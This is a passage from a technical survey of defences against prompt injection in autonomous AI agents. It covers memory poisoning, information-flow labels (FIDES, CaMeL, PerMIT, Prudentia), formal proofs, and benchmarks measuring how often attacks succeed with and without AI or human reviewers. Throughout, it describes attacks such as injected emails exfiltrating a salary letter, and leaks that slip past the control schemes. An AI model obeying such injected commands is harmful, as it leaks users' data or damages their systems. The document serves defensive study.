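Suppose the chance of compromise per run, p, is 0.1%. A user who calls on the mail assistant five times a day makes 35 runs a week, which gives a 3.4% chance of compromise that week. A version that checks the inbox every half hour makes 336 runs, which gives 28.5%. Even at this low rate per run, the chance over a year reaches 84% for the version run on request and almost 100% for the scheduled one.

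An estimate that assumes the runs are independent could be too high or too low. Both versions receive the same mail. If the half-hourly version only reads it sooner and in smaller batches, most of its extra runs contain nothing new, and a model that ignored a hostile email at 9:00 will probably ignore it again at 9:30. The number of new untrusted items would then be a better measure of exposure than the number of runs. Without the independence assumption, p = 0.1% means the weekly chance of compromise over 336 runs could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the runs all succeed or fail together, to 33.6%, if no two compromises fall in the same week.

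Memory makes things worse in a way that the formula doesn't capture. If an agent keeps nothing, a compromise ends with the run, and the expected number of compromised runs in the week is 336 × 0.001, or about 0.3. Suppose instead that the first compromise plants a note that corrupts every later run that week. The expected number is then

n − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

which is about 51. The chance of at least one compromise is still 28.5%. For the version with 35 requested runs, the same kind of note raises the expected number from 0.035 to about 0.6. Schedules and memory are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone, and a developer who has to keep the schedule can still reduce the damage by clearing or protecting the memory.

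### Separate sessions and grants that expire

The simplest repair gives each background run a session of its own, which ends when the run does. For the half-hourly inbox check, the developer could then claim:

The harness passes only "urgent" or "not urgent" from the background session to the user's conversation. Text from a stranger's email that the background session reads therefore cannot reach the conversation, as long as that session cannot write to the assistant's memory.

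Running unprompted work in an isolated session protects state integrity against the attack route in the heartbeat study, but only if the session's memory is isolated too. Shared notes can carry an attack between sessions, as they could under the Rule of Two. Zhang and colleagues also suggest isolated sessions, though they tested none of their remedies. Isolation is less convenient, because OpenClaw shares the session so that the agent can follow up on what it found.

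Separate sessions don't solve the problem of the old accountant. The user's permission also needs an end date, and the harness has to check the permission when the action runs, not only when the user sets it up. Ding and colleagues call the underlying rule "authority monotonicity", which means that a stored record may influence an action only under a current, unrevoked authority. Kochar and colleagues apply the same idea to queued work. If a company queues an export of user data and the user then withdraws permission, the software should check the user's current preference before exporting the data.

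A grant that expired at the end of June would have forced the assistant to ask before sending the July invoice. But an expiry date only limits how long a mistake can last. If a user with a 30-day grant changes accountants on the second day, the grant stays valid for another four weeks unless the user remembers to revoke it. The expiry date also doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the grant during that time.

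Kochar and colleagues built prototypes of two related checks. One compares every tool call with a versioned record of what the user agreed to, so the email sender and behaviour tracker added after six months stay off until the user approves them. The other handles travel bookings and refuses any action that needs approval if the user is unavailable.

Retries are a particular hazard for an agent working overnight. If a payment request gets no clear answer, the agent should find out what happened to the original request before trying again. After 24 hours, the payment company Stripe may discard the identifiers that catch duplicates, so a retry the next day could pay twice.

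The user can't always tell whether such checks are running. If the agent works on the user's own computer, the user can inspect what it kept and what it asked. If a cloud service completes a purchase overnight, the user has to trust the company that runs the service.

### Memory that keeps its origin

An agent that is supposed to learn from what it reads must keep some information between sessions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. A web page tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up, and the agent summarises the page in its notes. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent reads the note and sends the list. Filtering the note is difficult because it is in the agent's own words and looks harmless. A system that tracks where notes came from may also have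 lost the link to the web page when the agent paraphrased it.

Louck calls this laundering. It can also happen when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, or when an attacker plants several items that seem to confirm one another.

In Louck's design, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels each item as it enters memory, according to the channel it came through and never according to what it says. Items from outside cannot justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, and only the user's words and trusted tools can justify an action directly. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted. If D(x) is the authority of item x, and τ is any series of laundering steps, the design requires

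D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x)

so laundering can never raise an item's authority. When untrusted memory supplies the crucial value in an action, such as a payee or a recipient, the harness blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources support that value or the user approves that exact action. The approval works once.

Three theorems support the design. The first is that any gate that relies on content, or on a link that paraphrasing can break, lets some laundered item through. The second is that security fails if the monitor does not record an item's origin when the item is written to memory. The third is that the full design prevents untrusted memory from causing an unapproved action. A program checked the theorems by going through every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, which came to 3,270 states for the third theorem. It also checked that no single step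 can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck extends that result to memories of any size with a written argument that no program has checked in full.

All of this assumes the labels are correct. The gate requires two trusted sources, so an attacker who controls only one does not meet the requirement. When Louck gave the attacker control of two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

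In one set of tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against the defended agents in 4,032 runs, while 31.2% succeeded against undefended agents. The defended agents completed as many legitimate tasks as they did without the defense. Those tests traced values by matching text, and Louck says an attacker might evade this by disguising the values. The zero success rate is therefore weaker evidence than the theorems for a system that tracks values properly.

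TMA-NM protects an agent's actions but not its answers. It should stop the agent in the heartbeat study from installing the vulnerable software version, but it would still let the agent recommend that version.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also restricts what the agent can read. The model that plans and calls tools never receives untrusted memory directly. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory and returns an opaque reference to the text it finds. The planning model needs approval to read that text or use it in a sensitive tool, at a gate that displays the exact text.

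In their example, a user tells the agent their dentist's phone number, and a web page the agent finds contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the number to their sister. The agent's search for the number might return either the number or the hidden instruction, and the planning model can't distinguish the two. The gate shows the result to a reviewer, who accepts the number or rejects the instruction.

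Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. Action Integrity says that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input, timing and random choices but different untrusted memory:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the record of everything the system displayed and every decision at the gate, and Beh is what the agent did. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, so hidden text can influence it only through what the gate shows. Both theorems assume that labels follow the source, that stored items never change, and that the display is faithful. The proof assistant Lean checked them for a single user and for runs of any length. Neither this proof nor Louck's shows that a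 real harness follows the model.

Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value intends it for that tool. In tests with language models as reviewers, no attack succeeded. But even when the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded in only 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the agent's model, so the reviewers had little to catch.

The two designs treat approval differently, and for a standing agent this may matter more than the theorems. In PerMIT, an approval covers an exact value and a tool, with no limit on time, task or purpose. The old accountant's address, approved for email in March, would still pass the gate in July. Louck's single-use approval cannot be reused later, but a person has to be there to give it. Jiang and colleagues allow a language model to give approval when no person is available. The harness would still force every untrusted value through the gate, but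 any protection beyond that would depend on the reviewing model's measured error rate.

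## Which guarantees hold however autonomous the agent is?

A mail server that sends only to approved addresses enforces that limit whether or not the user checks each draft, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on the model resisting an attack. But an approved list is a crude control, because it ignores what a message contains and can't be used by an assistant that has to answer new customers. Information-flow control is a finer control of the same kind. It labels data by trust and secrecy, and blocks actions whose inputs carry the wrong labels.

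Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, show why such a control has to sit outside the model, by giving an upper bound on the risk that a forbidden action runs:

r(q + (1 − q)δ)

Here q is the chance that the attacker's forbidden text reaches the model, δ is the most often the model would propose the forbidden action without seeing that text, and r is the most often a later check misses such a proposal. Better filters lower q. If the later check never misses, r is zero and so is the risk, even when q is 1 and the model obeys every hidden command. (Their experiments used two very small models, so the formula is more useful than the rates they measured.)

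### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose software attaches two labels to each piece of data. The trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The secrecy label, in its more detailed form, is the set of people allowed to read the data. Both labels depend on where the data came from, so the software never has to judge whether a text looks malicious. For example, it labels any email from a stranger untrusted.

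Once the model has read several items, its output could depend on any of them. The harness therefore gives the output a combined label, written with the symbol ⊔:

T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A result that combines several items is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read every item may read the result. If only the user and the payroll office may read the salary letter, and only the user and their team may read a project update, then only the user may read a summary of both.

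Before a tool runs, the harness compares these labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

- Trusted action: a consequential action may run only if the model requested it on the basis of trusted data.
- Permitted flow: data may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Trusted action protects instruction integrity by preventing a stranger's email from leading to a consequential action. Permitted flow protects confidentiality by limiting what a message can reveal, though on its own it doesn't stop an injected command from triggering the message.

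*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) uses the same two policies but lets a tool that sends data out satisfy either one. A user can then deliberately send a private file to someone new, because the request came from trusted data. However, the either-or rule also permits some attacks. If the assistant has read only public web pages, everyone may read its output, so permitted flow holds for any recipient. A command hidden in one of those pages could then make the assistant exceed its authority by sending phishing emails from the user's account, even though no secret would leak.

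### One injected email, step by step

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to answer this morning's urgent emails. One email, sent by a stranger, contains a hidden command to send the stranger the user's salary letter. The model is completely deceived and follows the command.

| Step | Label of the new material | Combined label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
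| The assistant opens the stranger's email | Untrusted; user and stranger | Untrusted; user and stranger |
| It obeys and opens the salary letter | Trusted; user and payroll | Untrusted; user only |
| It asks to send the letter to the stranger | None | Untrusted; user only |

The last step fails both policies because the model made the request after reading untrusted text and the stranger is not among the permitted readers. The harness blocks the message without recognising the email as an attack. It let the assistant open the letter because neither policy restricts reading.

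If the developer always requires permitted flow, the user gets this guarantee:

If the harness checks every outgoing message and all labels are correct, someone who can only email the user cannot make the assistant send private text, copied or reworded, to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

It does not depend on whether the user approves messages, who started the run or how long the run lasts, so the guarantee is the same for the assistant with the confirm button, the one without it, and the one that wakes every half hour.

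This check also blocks useful work. Suppose the stranger is a new customer who wants to meet on Thursday, and the email contains no attack. The assistant reads the email and the user's private calendar, then writes "Thursday at ten is fine". The combined label is again untrusted and for the user only, so the harness has to refuse the reply or ask the user. Labels record where information came from, so they are the same for the harmless email and the attack.

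### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES and CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, reduce this problem by splitting the model's job in two, a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The harness stores each piece of untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. When the planning model uses that name in a tool call, the harness substitutes the text.

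In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program, and the plan can't depend on what the tools later return. FIDES is more flexible and hides a result only if showing it would worsen the label on what the planner has read. The planner may still read a hidden result, but from then on that label accounts for the result too.

With this design, the mail assistant's planner might see a list of this morning's senders, with each message body hidden. The developer can label a sender's address as trusted if the mail server authenticates it. The planner uses the quarantined model to check whether message 3 is urgent, and allows it to return only "yes" or "no". FIDES records the type of each answer alongside its labels, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because an attacker can control only one bit through that answer. The planner then has the quarantined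 model draft a reply from message 3 and Thursday's calendar, and requests that the harness send it to the sender.

The hidden command about the salary letter reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the letter. The attacker can still get the message marked as urgent and influence the draft. Since the quarantined model also has the calendar, it might list all of Thursday's appointments in the reply. Permitted flow would block both that reply and the legitimate one to a customer. The either-or rule would allow both, because the planner chose to send the reply without reading the attacker's text. Hiding text from the planner therefore protects the choice of action much better than it protects the contents of the reply.

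Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection. With the policy checks off, every planner tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding the text was not enough.

### Noninterference and what the proofs cover

Noninterference is the strongest standard property in this field. It requires that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, everything labelled trusted is the same in both, and that if they differ only in their secrets, everything labelled public is the same in both. PerMIT has a related theorem about protected memory, which also compares two runs.

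FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy. It controls where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. An assistant that replies to a meeting request only when Thursday is free reveals whether Thursday is free, even if the reply contains nothing from the calendar. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

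Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that indirect leaks can also get past CaMeL, even though it tries to track them. In their example, a program starts with a public marker that reads "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the marker as secret only when that change runs. If the balance is high, the change never runs and the marker stays public, so the program can email someone based on its value. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that it does not track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret bit by bit.

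Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value carries a label and every step of the program updates the labels. They proved a form of noninterference and checked the proof in Lean. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run, and it allows for the model's randomness. Unlike PerMIT's proof, it also applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

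The proof lets secrets affect whether a run finishes. If an observer compares two runs that differ only in hidden data, and the runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the difference Δ between the outcomes the observer could see satisfies

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, the probability of any visible outcome differs by at most two percentage points between the two runs.

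The language also lets a program endorse data, that is, relabel it from untrusted to trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but no theorem can show that the endorsed data is trustworthy. The proof treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, so it doesn't cover a real mail server. The developer still has to label sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

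An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file, as the task required. Labels can do little here except forbid such tasks, because the user had let the file's contents determine the payment. Planning before reading also contributed a lot to the high score. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the plan would never call the tool the attacker needed, so the labels were hardly needed.

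### A standard that allows intended disclosures

Noninterference would reject an assistant whose job is to tell anyone who asks when the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a standard that accepts it. The standard compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, they could also tell them apart by sending the reference agent some ordinary input. The agent can obey an injected "send your calendar" and still meet this standard, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting. It would fail if it obeyed an injected "also include the password reset code", because no meeting request would produce the code.

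Dongol proves that a simple control meets this standard. Any fixed plan is secure if, at the first untrusted read, the harness permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Withdrawing a tool later can fail, as in his example of an agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its send tool. An injected command can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. This supports the order that Meta recommends for an agent that changes its permissions partway through a session.

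The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that neither secrets nor the harness's replies affect when the model obeys. It doesn't apply to agents whose model freely chooses every call, such as the mail assistant in its original form, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. Dongol also warns that a harness that refuses every call would pass, since the reference agent would be equally useless, so developers have to test usefulness separately. For example, an assistant that loses its send tool when it opens the first email is very secure but can't reply to anyone.

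### Stronger guarantees and fewer interruptions

A harness that can prove an action complies with policy has no security reason to ask a person about it. Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of autonomy based on this. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that fail the policy check and so need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, adds these up over the tasks the agent completes:

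HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over every completed task i

The other measure is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. It completes the first without help, completes the second after two approvals, and fails the third after five approvals. Its HITL load is 2, because the five approvals in the failed task don't count. TCR@0 is one third and TCR@2 is two thirds.

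Kolluri and colleagues built the agent Prudentia on top of FIDES. It keeps the same enforcement but also gives its planner the labels and policies. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and which tool calls will follow. This should stop it from reading untrusted text needlessly and then having its next action blocked.

The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 are averages over five repetitions:

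| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | HITL load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels; asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Same agent with labels and policy checks | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent without labels, and it completed more tasks. The advantage depends on the model, though. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. HITL load means little without the completion rate, because an agent can lower its load by failing the tasks that need approvals. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of only 7.8, but it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the agent without labels.

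Prudentia needs fewer user approvals partly because it asks about data instead of actions. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent opens the email without the user's endorsement, everything afterwards is untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can make the calls without asking again.

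Asking the user one question instead of ten is more convenient but riskier. A user who overlooks an eleventh, malicious job in the email has authorised that too, whereas approving actions one by one would give them another chance to notice it. Endorsement is reasonable only if the prompt shows the whole text and the text is short enough to read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work.

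The other benchmark, WASP, tests a browser agent on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on a page that contains an attacker's instructions. Across four models and 84 test cases, attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. No attacks diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. Its completion rate was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and unchanged in the other. These tasks are about as favourable to the method as possible, because an agent can upvote a post without reading any untrusted text.

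On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assume that no attack succeeds, because the policy stops unsafe calls and the person refuses any malicious call that reaches them. The assumption about the person is doubtful, since Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. This is less of a problem for Prudentia than for an agent that asks about everything, because the software clears most actions and far fewer depend on a person.

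This reverses the order in Gartner's scheme, where an agent stops asking for approval and then needs more protection. With information-flow control, the protection comes first and lets the agent stop asking. If two agents do the same task with the same tools, the one that asks for approval less often could be safer.

### What it costs

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier defences of this kind lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They object that those figures compare a protected agent that gets no approvals with an unprotected one that effectively gets unlimited approvals. The objection is fair, but an agent working overnight would still complete fewer tasks, since nobody is there to approve its actions. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policies off and 18 with them on.

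The extra model calls also cost money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.38 cents for the simple agent with labels and 3.86 cents for Prudentia, about ten times as much. Prudentia's cost per task is still low enough that it is unlikely to deter anyone, and Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce it.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because the harness would enforce them as strictly as correct ones. Dongol points out that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. The mail assistant's developer could easily overlook this and label the whole calendar as trusted, and an attacker could then put a command in a meeting title. Dongol also requires that showing a reply to the user has no effect an attacker can observe, such as loading an image, which is the route EchoLeak used.

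Someone also has to write a policy for every tool. *SPA* (2026) notes that when systems use richer rules than simple labels, their guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Qu and colleagues doubt that this can work for agents with many third-party tools. These designs also assume that the tools aren't malicious, and many are. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign in which attackers planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public catalogue for OpenClaw. If the assistant's calendar tool secretly copies everything it handles to another server, the labels on its official inputs and outputs won't prevent the copying.

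### Bad decisions within the rules

An agent can also do harm when every label and tool is in order. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a gate that checks each action in more detail than a single label allows. It checks whether each important field has a valid source, whether the exact effect is authorised, and whether the action should happen at that moment. For the mail assistant, text from a stranger's email could appear as a quotation in the body, but it couldn't determine the recipient, mark the message as approved or make the assistant send it twice.

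In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting past the gate, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. He doesn't claim that the authorised actions were good ones, and says that a code change can be wrong even when every field is valid. The mail assistant has the same weakness. If the user asks it to send a customer a quote and the model gets the price wrong, the message still has the right recipient, discloses nothing secret and does what the user requested. Kolluri and colleagues likewise say that information-flow control can replace human approval for security but not in general.

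### Gaps in existing defences

In May 2026, Qu and colleagues checked eleven defences against their four integrity properties and found that none fully covered all four. They rated coverage of a property "full" only if the defence provably enforces it, and "partial" if an attacker could get around the mechanism.

| Defence | Instruction integrity | Data flow integrity | Judgment integrity | Tool integrity |
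|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Only what its policies specify | None | None |
| DRIFT, TaskShield | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

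PromptArmor and PIA-Detection try to find and remove injected text, while TaskShield has a model check whether each action fits the user's goal. Progent restricts tool calls through written policies, and DRIFT compares the agent's calls with a plan made in advance. The last five are for OpenClaw and mostly confine or inspect third-party add-ons. The three with something in every column have broad coverage but don't fully guarantee any property.

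These ratings are based on reading the designs without testing them against attacks, and CaMeL's are probably too generous. "Full" describes what its data-flow control is meant to do better than what the software does. Two months later, Garby and colleagues described the leaks in CaMeL's data tracking and noted that it has no theorem comparable to theirs.

A developer could combine defences, for instance by running a design like CaMeL inside a sandbox that limits what a malicious tool can reach. This would fill part of the last column, though the tool could still misuse any access the sandbox allowed. The judgment column would stay almost empty, because even a quarantined model has to read an email to decide how urgent it is.

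## Does risk jump at particular steps of delegation?

Gartner recommends more controls at every level, but a company with limited time for security reviews needs to know which step deserves the most attention. Risk might rise evenly as an agent gains freedom, or it might stay low until one change raises it sharply. The obvious candidates are letting an agent act instead of only advising, letting it act without approval, and connecting it to an open network.

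### What would show a jump

Suppose a tester runs the same attacks on the mail assistant in three settings and gets one of two invented sets of results:

| Setting | Attack success if risk climbs evenly | Attack success if risk jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Every action needs approval | 10% | 10% |
| Only sending needs approval | 35% | 12% |
| Nothing needs approval | 60% | 60% |

A tester who tried only the first and last settings would find the same 50-point rise whether risk grew gradually or jumped at one step. Showing a jump therefore requires testing at least three ordered settings while holding the model, tools, tasks, attacks and reviewer fixed. The rise at one step must also exceed the rises at the others by much more than chance would explain.

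Even then, the result depends on which settings the tester chose. Levels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined, so adding a setting between the last two, such as one where the agent asks only about unfamiliar recipients, might split the 48-point jump into two steps of 24. The jump would still matter if developers usually move directly between the original two settings.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, a 2025 experiment, nearly has the right design to test whether risk jumps at particular steps of delegation. An agent wrote messages for participants and needed their approval for every message, only for messages in which it detected sensitive information, or for none. But it measured participants' privacy concerns and trust, and did not include attacks on the agent.

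### An apparent jump in agent-written code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It sorted the sessions into three ordered groups by who wrote the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). It measured security by running Semgrep, a program that scans code for insecure patterns, before and after each commit.

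| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human only | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, at least 99% | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The first step adds 0.03 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines and the second adds 0.32, about ten times as much. Subtracting the fixes makes the difference clearer, because the net rate falls slightly at the first step, from 0.08 to 0.07, then rises to 0.39 at the second.

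But the developers chose how much to delegate. Someone might let an agent write all of a weekend prototype but write a payment system by hand, and the two projects would probably have different vulnerability rates whoever wrote the code. The developers were also early adopters, and a Semgrep finding isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

The line counts are another reason for caution. The rate for all commits together is 0.13, which is possible only if the agent-written group contributed at most about 6% of the lines, even allowing for rounding. That group makes up 41% of sessions, so the other commits must be much larger on average. If some of them contain bulk material that Semgrep rarely flags, such as data files, their rates will look low for reasons unrelated to the author's care.

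The groups also measure how much of the code the agent wrote, which isn't the same as how autonomously it worked. In the sessions that used Claude Code, developers objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts in every group. The figures are a good reason to scan agent-written code more thoroughly, but they don't show that handing the last of the writing to the agent causes the rise.

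### Switching one control at a time

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided self-selection by running the same agent with a control switched on and then off. It tested nine controls in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. The benchmark has 23 coding tasks and ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for 2,500 runs in total.

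In every task, the user makes a legitimate request and the attacker has planted material in the agent's environment. In one task, the user asks for a program that retries failed jobs and for some maintenance and release work. The maintenance documents describe emptying the job queue as necessary. The release documents contain instructions to upload a secret token and to run a "validation helper" that deletes recovery snapshots. The agent can complete the task without taking any of these steps.

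After each run, software checked files, databases and server records for each effect the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of these checks that found the effect, not the share of runs in which something went wrong. The retry task has five checks, so an agent that uploaded the token in every run but avoided the other four effects would have an attack success rate of 20%, even though every run ended in a leak.

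The table shows four of the comparisons, each going from less delegation to more. "Work completed" is the share of the legitimate task's checks that passed.

| Change | Attack success before | Attack success after | Work completed before | Work completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, then able to make changes | 0.8% | 8.3% | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| Network restricted, then open | 0.8% | 57.1% | 66.4% | 90.9% |
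| Only listed commands, then any command | 50.0% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Approval by an AI model, then no approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

Dropping approval produces the largest increase, at 66 points, but this doesn't establish that it is the most dangerous step, because each row comes from its own two tasks, with attacks written to test that control. The attack success rates after each change range from 8.3% to 98.1%, even though the agent has just lost a restriction in every row. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between the tasks.

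Each row also has only two settings, so we can't tell a jump from a steep slope. The experiment does show that a single control can make a very large difference with the same model.

### From approved to unapproved action

No person approved anything in the approval test. A second AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the harness's permission requests. The effect of removing it varied widely:

| Harness | Attack success with reviewer | Attack success without | Rise in points | Work completed with reviewer | Work completed without |
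|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 15.0 | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 55.0 | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 56.7 | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 85.0 | 60.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0 | 50.0% | 94.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 96.7 | 94.6% | 96.9% |

The same model reviewed requests for all six harnesses, so the differences probably come from which actions each harness sent it for approval. In Codex, most of the attacks succeeded because the harmful actions never reached the reviewer or because it allowed them. In Qwen Code, no attack succeeded, but the agent also failed half of the checks on its real work. Gemini CLI was the only harness in which the reviewer stopped nearly every attack with almost no loss of performance on real work.

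The headline figure comes mostly from one task, even though each setting had 360 checks. Each harness had 60 attack checks over 20 runs, and 50 of those 60 came from the retry task.

#### Why the size of the step varies

Let m be the attack success rate with no approval, and let c be the share of those successes that a reviewer prevents. With the reviewer, the rate is m(1 − c). Removing the reviewer therefore adds

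m − m(1 − c) = mc

In the test by Zhu and colleagues, m was 95.6% and c works out to about 69%. In the Trajectory Labs test of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, m was 19.03% and c was also about 69%. The match must be a coincidence, because the reviewers, models and attacks were all different, but it makes the tests easy to compare. The reviewers stopped the same share of attacks, but this lowered the rate of successful attacks by 66 percentage points in the first test and 13 in the second. For the Claude models in the second test, m was 0.09%, so no reviewer could have lowered the rate by more than a tenth of a point.

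The size of the step therefore depends on how often the model attempts something harmful and how good the reviewer is. If human reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions in the benchmark, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, removing the reviewers would raise attack success from about 83% to 96%. This is a rough illustration because the testers faced different commands, but it shows why the 66-point rise can't be used to estimate what happens when a person stops approving actions.

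#### The same harness at 100% and 0.09%

With approvals skipped, Claude Code had an attack success rate of 100% in Zhu and colleagues' test and an average of 0.09% in Trajectory Labs' test. One obvious difference is that Zhu and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code, while Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's own models. On the Trajectory Labs attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was about 200 times as vulnerable as the Claude models in Claude Code, so changing the model and harness can greatly affect vulnerability.

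The attacks were different too. Anthropic says that success in the Trajectory Labs scenarios would cause irreversible harm to the user, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Many of the benchmark's attacks look like ordinary project procedure, and in the retry task the user had asked for maintenance and release work. A model could be very good at recognising a request to steal a password and still follow an instruction in a maintenance document to empty a queue. Some of the benchmark's effects are also mild in themselves, such as a request to open a validation session, which is one of the five things checked in the retry task.

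The difference in scoring explains less of the gap between the two results. Trajectory Labs counted each attempt as a success or a failure, while Zhu and colleagues counted separate effects. But if every check found its effect, every run was compromised under either method. The model and the attacks must therefore account for most of the gap, and running the Claude models on the benchmark's tasks would help show how much each contributes.

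Older commercial models were vulnerable to well-disguised attacks. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, working tools for cloud servers, databases and email. They gave a plausible reason for each malicious instruction, and on average 84.8% of attacks succeeded.

Their test also found an average attack success rate of 90.55% for agents that chose each tool call as they went and 79.05% for agents that wrote a plan first. With a plan, Gemini's rate fell by 20 points, while DeepSeek-v3's rose by 2. Gemini's fall is larger than the effect of Codex's reviewer in the Trajectory Labs test, although nobody had changed the agent's tools or added an approval gate. A company that records only the approval setting would miss a difference of this size.

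#### A test with four settings

One experiment on approval has enough settings to look for a jump in risk. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), the attacker controls a router, a service that relays messages between the harness and the company hosting the model. The study compares four increasingly permissive modes of Claude Code: a planning mode that should change nothing, a mode that approves edits automatically, auto mode, and a mode with no permission checks. The defences failed every time in all four modes, so risk did not jump between any of them.

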